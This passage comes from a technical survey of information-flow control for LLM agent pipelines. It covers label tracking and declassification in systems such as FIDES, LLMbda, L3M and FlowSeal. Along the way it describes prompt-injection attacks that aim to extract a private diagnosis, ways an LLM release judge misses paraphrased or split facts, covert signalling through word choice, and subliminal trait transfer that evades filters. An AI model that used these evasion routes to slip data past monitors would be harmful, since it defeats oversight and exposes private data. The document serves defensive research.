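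A harness that retries would still leak more than one bit in the long run, because the argument for a one-bit limit assumes a deterministic program, and language models sample their output. Suppose that only plants 3 and 5 are possible and equally likely, and that label checks stop 2% of runs for plant 3 and 4% for plant 5. An observer who sees whether one run stopped can guess the right plant 51% of the time. After counting the stops in 100 independent runs, the observer can guess right 72% of the time. Any claim about how much such a harness leaks therefore has to include a limit on the number of attempts.

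### Rehearsing on artificial data

Putting the retry loop inside the tracked program closes the leak in CaMeL, because the label of the data that caused a failure then carries over to the next attempt. However, one failure can then make the agent useless. If an attempt fails after the agent reads an untrusted web page, the next plan is also untrusted, and tools such as the one that sends money will reject it.

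RANDORI, the banking agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, avoids this by rehearsing on artificial data. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes a plan, and the harness runs it on an invented bank account. The tool that reads files always returns the same placeholder text, and tools that would send money or change a password do nothing.
2. If the plan fails, the harness gives the model the error and asks for another. Since no real data has affected the error, it adds no restrictive label.
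3. When a plan works, or the attempts run out, the model writes a final version and the harness runs it on the real account.

Repeated failures during the rehearsal cannot reveal anything about the real account. The rehearsal also avoids duplicate payments, which can occur in live retries when one plan fails after making a payment and the next plan makes it again.

The drawback is that errors in the real run are hard to recover from. The rehearsal does not raise information-flow errors, so a plan can pass it and then fail a label check on real data. LLMbda also has no built-in way for a program to catch an error and continue. Garby and colleagues suggest simulating the label checks during the rehearsal.

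Hiding the root question from executors would require further changes. RANDORI's planner reads the user's request before the rehearsal, so the number of attempts can depend on the request. The rehearsal also leaves the tool for quarantined calls in place, so if the executors were quarantined calls, they could receive prompts about plant 5 during the rehearsal. The harness would have to keep the plant's name out of the request or replace the executors with stand-ins until the rehearsal ends.

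### Can a tracker ignore implicit flows?

For confidential data, FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which ignores implicit flows. Costa and colleagues argued that noninterference would forbid too many useful calls, and they pointed out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system, make the same compromise to stop data theft. They acknowledged that an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer "limited information" from it.

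Garby and colleagues reply that this kind of guarantee is weakest when a program can easily turn data into control flow and back. A short loop is enough:

```
for p in plants:
    if p == plant_under_review: copy = p
```

The list of plants is public, so a tracker that ignores implicit flows labels `copy` public, even though its value is the secret. The program can then put `copy` in any subquestion. For a longer secret, the program can repeat the loop for each character, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. Garby and colleagues also object that someone examining a run cannot tell whether the system let a value through as an intended exception or by mistake.

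How much these leaks matter depends on who wrote the program. In *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, Bay and Askarov argue that ignoring leaks through termination is defensible in code trusted not to exploit them, but that untrusted code calls for a stronger property that covers them. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) argues for also distinguishing why a program stopped, so that an application can accept a small leak caused by a poor phone signal but not one that an attacker engineered.

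The same distinction applies to branches. A programmer can inspect every branch in a short, fixed harness and may reasonably decide that none of them reveals much. When a model writes the plan after reading the root question, there is no useful limit on what the plan can reveal. Even a planner that isn't trying to leak anything may choose design B because it saves seven calls, and executor 5 then learns the plant with certainty.

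Costa and colleagues' objection about useful calls is strongest when the planner has read the secret, because every later decision then inherits the secret's label. FIDES's own variables can prevent this by keeping the secret out of the planner's context. As long as that context is public, the planner's decisions are public too, and a tracker with a program-counter label can allow the calls that follow from them. How much strict tracking restricts useful calls therefore depends largely on whether the planner reads the plant's name.

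Strict tracking rules out design B, and design A needs seven more calls. A company choosing among eight thousand suppliers would need 7,999 more, and might prefer to leak some information to a few executors.

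## Releasing a limited amount of information on purpose

The company with 8,000 suppliers could sort them into 80 groups of 100 and let the harness call only the executors in the group that contains the supplier under review, which takes 100 calls instead of 8,000. An executor that receives the question can then infer that the supplier is one of 100, so its chance of guessing correctly rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 100. With groups of equal size, dividing the number of calls by n multiplies that chance by n.

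The harness has to declassify the group before acting on it. Almost any subquestion worth tailoring to the root question needs this kind of release. The claim about an executor then changes from "it learned nothing about the secret" to "it learned nothing beyond this release", and the release needs a definition as exact as the secret's.

### Making the release part of the claim

Suppose that plants 1 to 4 are in the north and plants 5 to 8 in the south, and that the company is willing to reveal the region of the plant under review. The harness could run this code:

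```
region = declassify(region_of(plant_under_review))
for p in plants:
    if region_of(p) == region:
        answers[p] = ask(COMMON_QUESTION, records[p])
```

It makes four calls instead of eight, and executor 5's chance of naming the right plant rises from 1/8 to 1/4. The region is the same in every run, so running this code again reveals nothing more.

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* (2004), gave a definition that fits this case. Write r(s, x) for the released value, here the region, and V(s, x) for the executor's view, as before. Delimited release requires that

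if r(s, x) = r(s′, x), then V(s, x) = V(s′, x).

An executor must therefore receive the same context for two plants in the same region. If r is a constant, the definition reduces to noninterference, and if r is the plant's name, it protects nothing. For a harness that makes random choices, the natural version requires equal probabilities instead of equal views.

The definition applies r to the original secrets, which prevents a trick called laundering. Suppose the company lets every executor see the average cost of the eight plants, which they otherwise couldn't see because of label creep. A program could overwrite all eight costs with the cost of plant 5 and then release "the average". The release statement looks as the company intended, but it reveals plant 5's exact cost. Delimited release rejects the program because two sets of records with the same true average but different costs for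 plant 5 would produce different outputs.

### Who controls the release

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Dimensions and Principles of Declassification* (2005), sorted the many definitions of this kind by the question each one answers: what a program releases, who controls the release, where it happens, and when. For the plants, the "what" is the region. The "who" might be the manager. The "where" is the one line of code that may relabel data, together with the labels it may move the data between. The "when" might be a rule that nothing leaves before the board has met. Answering one question leaves the others open. For example, delimited release restricts only what is released, so it allows a release that an outsider provoked as well as one that the manager ordered.

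Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers defined in 2001, restricts who can influence what is released. An attacker who can change the untrusted parts of a system must not learn more than one who only watches. Suppose that after a first round of answers, the combining call chooses one further fact about the plant to release. Plant 5's records include a supplier's page that recommends first finding out whether the plant has its own harbour, and only plant 5 has one. If the combining call follows this advice, the supplier has chosen what the executors learn. The programmer or the manager has to choose the fact instead.

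In FIDES, Costa and colleagues obtain a form of this property from a policy that allows consequential tool calls only in a trusted context. Without a separate check on who may read the data, secrets can still leave the system, but untrusted text cannot have prompted the call. They argue that such releases can be assumed to be intentional. That assumption is optimistic, since they also point out that models misinterpret users and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted.

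### Counting the possible answers

The simplest way to limit how much a release reveals is to limit the number of values it can take, since a release with n possible values reveals at most log₂ n bits.

FIDES includes this limit in its labels. When the planner queries a quarantined call about a hidden variable, it supplies a type for the answer, and constrained decoding restricts the model's output to that type. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry, with yes/no values below choices from a short list, and those below free text. Each label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual security label and μ is the type. A policy can accept a yes/no answer drawn from an untrusted web page, because the page can influence it by at most 1 bit, and still reject a sentence from the same page. The same labels can support declassification. For example, a policy might let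 the executors read a value that depends on the root question if its type is a choice between "north" and "south". Garby and colleagues note that this option was switched off in the evaluation of FIDES, so there are no results on how it performs.

When a harness releases several answers, the total leak can be as large as the sum of their limits. Suppose it releases the plant's region, then whether the plant makes metal or plastic parts, then whether it opened before 2000. If each answer splits the remaining plants evenly, the chance of guessing the plant rises from 1/8 to 1/4, then to 1/2, and the third answer identifies it. Together the answers reveal the plant, although each stayed within its 1-bit limit. The total leak can also be smaller than the sum. If every southern plant made plastic parts and every northern plant made metal ones, the second answer would reveal nothing new.

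FIDES's labels cannot track the total number of bits released. Joining two labels joins their types, and joining two yes/no types gives another yes/no type, so a context with three yes/no answers would have the same type label as a context with one. Enforcing a total limit of 1 bit would also require a counter.

The count of possible values must also include the case in which nothing arrives. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) counts refusals in this way for a harness that checks each tool call against a set D of declared capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. Each call ends in one of the capabilities or in a refusal, so it conveys at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits. With ten capabilities and eight calls, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences, which can convey at most 27.7 bits. This figure excludes any information in the calls' arguments,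 which may contain free text. For the plants, a harness that releases "north", releases "south" or stops has three possible outcomes. If the plant's name determines which one occurs, the best guess is correct with probability 3/8 instead of 1/4.

A model that has read the root question can also leak information by choosing what to ask. The answer "yes" carries 1 bit only if the question was fixed beforehand. A decomposer that can choose between "Is the plant in the south?" and "Does the plant have a harbour?" reveals something by its choice, and if it can word the question freely, restricting the answer to yes or no does very little to limit the leak.

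### Relabelling on one axis at a time

A program that may relabel data no longer satisfies noninterference, so the question is how much of the guarantee remains. LLMbda, a language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, has an endorsement operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted. In their example, a quarantined call reads an email and sorts it into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The tool that sends email accepts only trusted text, so the program endorses the category first. Someone who plants an instruction in the email can change which category appears but cannot put their own text in the subject line.

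To state what survives, Garby and colleagues split each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part. If a program endorses a value labelled l₂ with the target label l₁, the result gets the label

pc ⊔ ⟨integrity part of l₁, confidentiality part of l₂⟩,

where pc is the program-counter label. Endorsing a secret password therefore makes it trusted but leaves it secret. Theorem 2, which they call insulated TIPNI, extends this to whole programs. Take an observer who may see data of any integrity, trusted or not, but only some levels of secrecy. For every such observer, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference still holds, however often the program endorses data and whatever an attacker puts in the untrusted inputs. A designer who needs endorsement to get useful work out of the agent gives up nothing on confidentiality.

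The theorem doesn't depend on what the two parts mean, so they can be swapped. Relabelling then weakens confidentiality, which is declassification, and the theorem guarantees that this cannot turn untrusted data into trusted data. However, the theorem then can't support a claim about what an executor learned, because it no longer protects secrecy.

A finer division helps more. If labels are sets of categories, the designer can put "plant under review" on one side and every other category on the other. Theorem 2 should then show that an executor learns nothing about the other plants' records, no matter how the program relabels the plant's name. This is a coarse version of "nothing beyond the release", because it treats the whole name as released. To claim that the program released only the region, the designer still needs delimited release.

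The pc in the formula also determines where the program can release information. If the program has already branched on the plant's name, pc includes the root question's label, and anything the program relabels inside the branch gets that label again. A programmer therefore cannot fix design B by declassifying the question just before sending it to executor 5. The release has to come before the branch, as in the code for the regions, where a reviewer can find it on one line.

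Garby and colleagues also describe two wrappers that restrict endorsement when a model writes the code. The first marks each value it endorses and stops the run if the program tries to endorse that value again or endorse anything computed from it. Without this wrapper, an attacker's text that passed one endorsement could end up in generated code that can endorse more data. The second wrapper endorses only values from a fixed list. It relabels a copy of the value before comparing the copy with the list, because a comparison with the untrusted value would raise pc and cancel the endorsement. Garby and colleagues put the attacker's influence at log₂ n bits for a list of n values and leave a formal proof to future work. Since the program can also detect that a value was not on the list, log₂(n + 1) seems safer.

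### Metering what has been read

Restricting an answer to a type limits how much information that one answer can release. But a long-running agent may read thousands of pages and send hundreds of messages, and at no point can anyone tell which words came from which source. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon, and an appendix sets out a design for this problem that the current version of the runtime does not implement.

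Each kind of sensitive data, such as payroll, has its own label K, and the runtime keeps two running totals for it. The first, ingress[K], counts the bytes of K that the agent has read. The second, egress[K], counts every byte the agent has sent since it first read any K. The design counts at the point of reading because text loses its origin once a model has worked on it. The justification is the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory that nobody can gain information about a source by processing what they received from it. The output can't carry more about K than the agent's state does, and the state can't hold more than entered it. This gives

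leak(K) ≤ min(ingress[K], egress[K]).

The most an agent can leak is the total number of bytes of K it has read or the total number of bytes it has sent, whichever is smaller. An agent that has read 64 bytes of K and sent two 50-byte requests, 100 bytes in total, can have leaked at most 64 bytes.

The bound holds only if the runtime measures every route that information can take, so the runtime treats data from a source that matches no rule as non-public. When one agent writes to another, the runtime counts the message against the sender and adds the sender's labels to the receiver's. When an agent saves a file, the runtime records a bound for that file and ties it to a hash of the contents. If someone swaps the contents, the hash no longer matches, and the runtime counts the file's full size against whoever reads it.

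Counting bytes can greatly overstate how much of a small secret could leak. The question "Summarise this plant's output, costs and orders for the last three years" is 72 bytes long, so if the decomposer wrote it after reading the root question, the runtime would allow for a leak of 576 bits, although the plant's name contains only 3 bits. Sending nothing can also leak information without adding to the egress total. If an agent sends a message only when the plant is in the north, the absence of a message reveals that the plant is in the south.

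Eisenach and colleagues have a better method for small releases, which uses two agents. Only the private agent has the secrets, and only the public agent has network access. The public agent writes a menu of N options, and the private agent replies with the number of the option it chooses. That reply carries at most log₂ N bits, however much the private agent has read.

A pipeline could use the same arrangement to recover some of the flexibility of design C. A model call that never reads the root question writes four sets of subquestions, perhaps on closing costs, output, staffing and leases. The decomposer reads the root question and picks one set, which the harness sends to all eight executors. The choice reveals at most 2 bits. If the decomposer could pick separately for each executor, there would be 4⁸ combinations, or 16 bits, which is more than enough to identify the plant. The limit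 also depends on who wrote the options. If the private agent had composed them from its secrets, L3M would count them against the limit as it does ordinary text.

### Approving and recording each release

Sometimes nobody can list the useful releases in advance, and a person has to judge them one by one. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents that asks a human to approve one particular message to one particular recipient. The approval works only once, and the agent can't pass it on. It covers a digest of the exact content, the versions of the sources, their labels, the task's permissions and a deadline. If any of these changes before the message is sent, the approval no longer applies. If the program crashes and nobody can tell whether the message went out, the runtime treats the approval as used.

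The approval doesn't change any labels, so the source stays as restricted as before and the next message that draws on it needs its own check. Relabelling the source permanently requires a separate permission that the model's ordinary memory tools cannot request. Zhang doesn't claim a noninterference theorem for the system, and this mechanism wouldn't establish one, because an approval controls which characters leave but not how much they reveal. A manager may find the question "What severance pay would this plant owe?" harmless, but how much it reveals to executor 5 depends on what the decomposer would have asked about another plant, and the approval request doesn't include that.

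A useful record of a release therefore has to include the rule that allowed it as well as the released text. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) partly meets this requirement. A model may propose a release, but trusted code has to convert it to a standard form, validate it and issue it. The record lists the value's type, where it came from, where it may go, and which code released and validated it. Typical releases are a time interval, a file path or a choice from a fixed list. Free-text explanations do not qualify. Other systems, such as the one in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), have a second model judge releases, and that model's mistakes are the remaining way for data to leak.

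*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) restricts how information can be used after its release. In its example, a scheduling agent has access to the reason its user is busy, but the coordinator needs only a time. The application lists candidate messages, from the full explanation down to a single free slot. The system discards those that wouldn't let the coordinator do its job, then sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. The message carries its purpose, its recipient, an expiry time, and rules on forwarding, logging and storage. In tests where a simpler filter released identical text, both systems protected the content about equally well at the moment of sending, but only MNC then blocked unauthorised forwarding, logging, storage and late retrieval. These rules can't keep a region from an executor that has already read it, so in a pipeline they matter mainly for keeping the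 region from other executors and from later calls.

MNC can also keep a ledger. It charges each release for the risk it adds, given what has already gone out, and refuses once the total reaches a budget B:

charge(d) = max{0, risk(history + d) − risk(history)}, and the sum of the charges ≤ B.

Releasing the region a second time should therefore use none of the budget, which is more accurate than adding 1 bit every time. But the risk is only an estimate, so the budget's guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate. The agent's choice among the candidates or its refusal may also reveal information. Xu and colleagues tested against five attackers, including one that observes both choices and refusals.

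### Limits for each agent and for the whole pipeline

In a longer pipeline, each call may hold secrets of its own and pass a small amount of information on to the next. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ask what a limit on each agent implies for the final output. Agent i has a secret Sᵢ, and its output reveals at most εᵢ bits about that secret, measured as mutual information. If the secrets are independent and each agent receives earlier ones only through the previous agent's output, Theorem 4.1 bounds the information in the last output about all n secrets by

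2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₙ.

With ten agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, that comes to 102.3 bits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leaks grow as they pass from one agent to the next and that early agents need the strictest limits.

The doubling appears to come from the proof, not from the pipelines. If the agents' other inputs are fixed, the last output's information about all the secrets equals its information about the last agent's secret, which is at most εₙ, plus its information about the earlier secrets once the last is known. The second amount can't exceed the previous output's information about those earlier secrets, because the last agent received them only through that output. Repeating the argument back to the first agent gives a bound of ε₁ + … + εₙ, or 1 bit for the ten agents. They report that leaks in their experiments grew with the number of agents, and *PRISM* (2026)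 also found secrets in more final outputs as a pipeline grew from one agent to four, but a plain sum would rise with length too.

Their warning that limits on single agents may not protect the whole pipeline still holds when agents share inputs. In a variant of the earlier reference-number example, the first agent adds a random number to the plant's number, and the second agent, which has the same random number, subtracts it. The first output alone reveals nothing about the plant, and the second agent has no secret to leak. Both agents satisfy a limit of zero bits, yet the final output is the plant's number. A bit limit for a pipeline therefore has to cover everything an observer can combine, including shared files and random numbers.

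### When a few bits do most of the harm

All these limits count every bit equally. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, objects that limiting how much information leaks may not limit the harm. The argument starts from Lampson's service program, which can leak a little of the customer's data through the bill. If an ordinary program leaked one bit of a long financial record, that bit would probably be unimportant, but a program that can reason about the recipient may leak the answer to the question that matters most, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the program and the recipient already understand which fact is worth knowing, the program doesn't need to use any of the channel's capacity to identify that fact.

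Schroeder de Witt doesn't dispute the classical bounds, only the step from few bits to little harm. At least one of three conditions has to hold for that step to work:

- The sender is not strategic, so it will not pick out the most damaging fact.
- The sender and the recipient lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy (the average uncertainty) of the most damaging fact.

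This argument is conceptual, without experiments, and doesn't show how often current models behave strategically in this sense, but the conditions are useful for comparing designs. Code that computes the region meets the first condition because a programmer chose the fact and the code can't substitute another. A decomposer that words its own subquestions may not meet it, even if it isn't trying to leak anything, because it looks for the subquestion most relevant to the decision. The second condition is hard to rely on when the decomposer and the executors are copies of the same model.

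The third condition is reasonable when harm requires many details, such as a whole customer list, but very strict when a single fact is enough. The answer to whether plant 5 is the one under review has an entropy of 0.54 bits, so a single yes/no answer, which can carry up to one bit, exceeds the limit. If one person in a thousand has a diagnosis, learning whether a given person has it conveys only 0.011 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Even a channel below the limit can shift the odds, and repeated use adds to its capacity.

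When a release comes from a fixed list, a designer can check how much the most revealing answer gives away, instead of the average over all answers. "Is the plant in the south?" and "Is it plant 5?" both take one bit to answer, and both raise the average chance of a correct guess from 1/8 to 1/4. But either answer to the first question leaves four possible plants, while a yes to the second leaves only one. A rule that every answer must leave at least four candidates would allow the first question and forbid the second. The rule must also cover any set of answers that an observer can combine. To apply it to a subquestion that the decomposer writes in its own words, the designer would have to know what else the decomposer might have written.

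## What labels miss in natural language

Design C is hard to secure because the decomposer reads the root question and words every subquestion itself. Unlike a release from a fixed list, a sentence has no known set of alternatives. Noninterference is still the right property, but a tracker can enforce it only by blocking every subquestion, including harmless ones. Information can also reach an executor by a route that the formal model of the pipeline leaves out, such as the executor's weights or the time a response takes. A correct proof about the executor's context does not cover information that arrives this way.

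### Provenance and meaning

A label records where a text came from, not what it means. Checking the words isn't a reliable way to release only harmless subquestions either. A filter that rejects any subquestion containing "plant 5" would still pass "the fifth plant" and "our only site with a harbour". A longer list of forbidden phrases won't fix this, because what a sentence reveals depends on what its reader knows as well as on its wording. The harbour phrase, for example, identifies the plant only to a reader who knows which site has a harbour.

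More elaborate checks on the text have the same weakness. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, pattern-matching detectors miss reworded facts, and numerical measures of sentence similarity fail on short or restructured text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the difficulty to the policy itself. In a rule against sharing sensitive data, what counts as "sensitive" varies with context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express. Systems that have to release free text therefore tend to use a model to judge it.

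### A model as release judge

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes one such system, FlowSeal. It protects an assistant that holds someone's private records and also corresponds with outsiders. In the running example, the assistant of a woman named Jane holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife Emily tries to obtain it. FlowSeal combines ordinary taint tracking with a model that makes the final decision:

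1. Before the run, the owner or an automated tool registers each sensitive record, along with the people who may receive it.
2. When the assistant reads an email or document, code compares it with the registered records and notes any that it contains.
3. When the assistant tries to write to a shared page or send a message, code checks the recipient. Trusted recipients may receive anything, and blacklisted ones nothing.
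4. For everyone else, code collects the records that the recipient may not receive and passes them to a separate model call, together with the proposed text. This call, the judge, answers "safe" or "blocked".

The judge doesn't see the conversation, so Emily cannot influence it by presenting her request as innocent. The assistant cannot skip the check, because code calls the judge on every write to such a recipient. FlowSeal's theorem guarantees that no text derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the judge wrongly answers "safe". The proof is short, because taint tracking blocks everything that the judge doesn't release. It doesn't establish how often the judge is wrong.

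The experiments used three attacks in which Emily never openly asks for the diagnosis. In one, she shares a page with a blank section for Jane's professional notes. In another, she mixes true and invented facts about Mark and asks the assistant to delete the wrong ones. The facts left on the page are then the true ones, even though the assistant has written nothing sensitive. In the third, she asks for a one-word reply by email, while a shared page contains instructions for the assistant to write the details on that page.

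Against an assistant whose prompt told it to verify identity and consent step by step, these attacks obtained 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items, respectively, across 105 scenarios with three runs each. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 38.5%, but its table gives 43.8%.) With FlowSeal they obtained 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. A further test replaced the judge with a fixed answer, using the first attack and a set of harmless tasks:

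| Judge's answer | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The middle row is close to strict taint tracking without declassification. The assistant completed none of the harmless tasks, because every outsider counted as unauthorised and the simulated data owners ignored requests for consent. The leak rate in that row should have been zero, and the reported 1.3% may reflect errors by the model that scored the leaks. Replacing that model changed FlowSeal's leak rate from 0.5% to 0.8% or 1.0%, so differences of about one percentage point mean little.

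Paraphrase is the judge's main weakness. It sometimes misses sensitive facts when the assistant rephrases them or puts them inside longer sentences, and it sometimes blocks harmless messages that merely mention a record by name. A small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts found no leaks, but it counted only sensitive facts that appeared word for word. The designers also suggest that an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. In one recorded failure, the assistant released a health detail that nobody had registered, so the judge had nothing to compare it with.

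The judge can also be inconsistent. In one run, it marked a vague rewrite "safe" when the assistant submitted it for review, then "blocked" when the assistant tried to put it on the page. This matters because an assistant may rewrite and resubmit a text after each refusal. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of revealing texts, independently each time, it would pass at least one of five rewrites about 10% of the time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects more generally that nobody has a formal specification of which messages such a judge should allow after which events, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy consistently.

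In the eight-plant example, even a judge that never misread a sentence would lack necessary information, because it is given only one subquestion and not what the decomposer would have written about another plant. Showing it all eight subquestions would expose some differences between them, but not what the decomposer would have written in each case had the plant been different.

### Wording that depends on the secret

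A model can follow an instruction to omit a fact and still let the fact affect its choice of words. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, using 64 invented incident reports. Each report had to go to one of 16 destinations, depending on its fault type and severity. It also contained one of four variants of administrative details that were irrelevant to the destination. The one-bit secret was whether the variant's number was odd or even. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read each report and wrote a message giving the fault type, the severity and a short summary. Its prompt forbade it to disclose the administrative details. A simple program then extracted the destination from the message.

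When the prompt forbade disclosing administrative details, 18.8% of the model's messages still stated at least one. When the prompt asked for the details, 61.1% did. Pandey and colleagues also calculated how likely the model would have been to write each message after reading each of the 64 reports. From this they estimated that a message carried 0.26 bits of information about the secret when the prompt forbade disclosure, and 0.74 bits when it asked for the details.

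Their figures imply that an observer who knew these probabilities could guess the secret correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Open disobedience would account for only 9.4 percentage points of this improvement (half of 18.8%), even if every message that stated an administrative detail gave the secret away completely. At least the other half must come from messages that state no such detail, through differences in wording or in what the summary includes.

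An executor would probably learn less than this observer, because it doesn't have the exact probabilities. The study also used one very small model and one artificial task. A larger model would probably obey the instruction more often, but its wording might still depend just as much on what it had read.

Suppose the designer of design C tells the decomposer to ask every executor about output without hinting at which plant is under review. The decomposer might still ask for monthly instead of yearly figures in 30% of its questions about the plant under review and 10% of its questions about the others. An executor that knows these rates and is asked for monthly figures can raise its estimate that its plant is under review from 12.5% to 30%. With three independent cues of this strength in the question, the estimate rises to 79%. A judge that read the question would probably find nothing wrong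 with it.

Collecting more subquestions does not solve this if the log omits the root question behind each one. Pandey and colleagues give an example with two senders whose messages consist of a destination and a digit, 0 or 1. One sender picks the digit at random, and the other copies the secret bit. Both produce every message equally often and send every incident to the right place, but only the second reveals the secret bit. They prove that message frequencies determine how much leaks only if either the message or the secret never varies. A sender can exploit this to hide information in ordinary-looking text.

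Replacing messages with fixed strings works better than monitoring their wording. In another test, Pandey and colleagues had code read the destination from each message and forward only one of 16 fixed strings, or a rejection. This did not change the routing. A correct string depends only on the true destination, so only routing mistakes can depend on the secret. With 1.4% of incidents misrouted, the string can carry at most 0.028 bits about the secret.

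A harness could likewise replace each subquestion with the nearest one from a fixed list, so that the decomposer could no longer signal anything through tone or level of detail. But design C gives the decomposer the root question so that it can choose different questions for different plants, whereas the correct message in the incident task didn't depend on the secret. The decomposer can still make that choice from a fixed list, so the designer still has to limit how many bits the choice conveys.

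### What readers can infer

How much a text reveals also depends on what the reader already knows. *Beyond PII* (2025) summarises research in which language models inferred people's location, age, income and sex from their writing. Staab and colleagues published an influential test of this ability in 2023, and *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses an adapted version of their prompt. In the adapted version, the model receives one author's Reddit comments and must reason step by step about their content and language before making three guesses at an attribute.

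More recent work has moved from guessing people's attributes to identifying them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent internet access and pseudonymous profiles or conversations. The agent identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, an interview project, with high precision. They estimate that a human investigator would need hours to do the same. They also built a method to match people across two collections of pseudonymous text. A model extracts details that might identify each person, searches the other collection for similar entries, and compares the best candidates more closely to eliminate false matches.

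A decomposer that avoids naming the plant has the same problem as these pseudonymous writers. It might send executor 3 the question, "Could this plant take over castings for the shipyard customers if another site stopped making them?" If the executor's training data includes trade news that only plant 5 supplies shipyards, the executor can identify the plant under review. The inference requires both the question and the outside fact, so neither would look like a leak on its own.

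Noninterference rules out such inferences whatever the executor already knows. A judge can't guarantee this, because it can block only what it recognises as revealing. If the executor is a stronger model than the judge, or can search the web when the judge can't, it may make connections the judge missed. If contexts are stored, a better model or a newly published fact may also make an old subquestion easier to interpret later.

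### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, they tell one model, the teacher, in its prompt that it loves a particular animal. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers, and a filter discards any response that contains anything but numbers. A second model, the student, starts from the same base model and trains on the remaining sequences without the teacher's prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's animal more often than a control student does.

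In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated this with 10,000 sequences for each student. They found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. The effect also varied by trait, and Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on the corresponding sequences. In an extension to politicians, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of responses after training on numbers from a teacher primed to favour him, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

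Inspecting the sequences would probably not have revealed the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the frequencies of the numbers could carry the signal. They took sequences from an unprimed model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often the primed teacher used each number. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. The new sequences retained 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. A slight shift in frequencies can evidently influence a student that trains on thousands of sequences, even if no single sequence looks unusual.

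Researchers disagree about the conditions for transfer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by learning a small adjustment to a model's weights. A setting called rank limits how complex the adjustment can be. They found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

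Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank and found a different pattern, in which the lowest-rank adapters transferred the most. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that had trained all its weights. More data strengthened the effect. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights, so transfer doesn't require LoRA.

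A test under one prompt can also miss a trait that appears under another. One of Nief and colleagues' student models named wolves in 50.4% of responses when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without that prompt. The baseline was 8.9%.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Tang and colleagues later found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but it was usually far weaker. Among Pythia students that came from the same model as their teacher, 97% favoured the target animal more than any control student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the original training data differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Using different base models for the decomposer and the executors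 should therefore reduce this kind of transfer, but it doesn't rule it out.

A model judge can miss traces of a hidden preference even in ordinary prose. In phantom transfer, a related effect that Feng and colleagues also studied, the teacher model answers everyday instructions instead of continuing number sequences. A judge that knows the preference removes any answer in which it detects even a subtle sign of it, yet student models still acquire the preference from the remaining answers. Later work found that people and models can often spot traces of the preference in the answers the judge kept.

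### Weights as a channel between runs

Companies often train models on the outputs of other models, so an executor's weights can carry information out of earlier runs. Suppose the manager asks about plant 5 in March. In April the company filters all plant names out of the text from March and trains the executors' model on it. In May the manager asks about plant 2, using design A, which sends every executor the same fixed question. The plant the manager names in May doesn't affect any executor's context, so deterministic noninterference holds, even though the executors' weights might still contain information about March.

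The property misses this because it treats the model as one of the fixed items, x, in V(s, x). It compares possible secrets in May while keeping the weights the same. To cover March, the claim would have to treat the March question as the secret, include training as a step in the program, and count the weights as part of what the executor sees. The join rule could then assign a label to the new weights θ′, which came from the old weights θ and the training texts d₁, …, dₙ:

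label(θ′) = label(θ) ⊔ label(d₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(dₙ).

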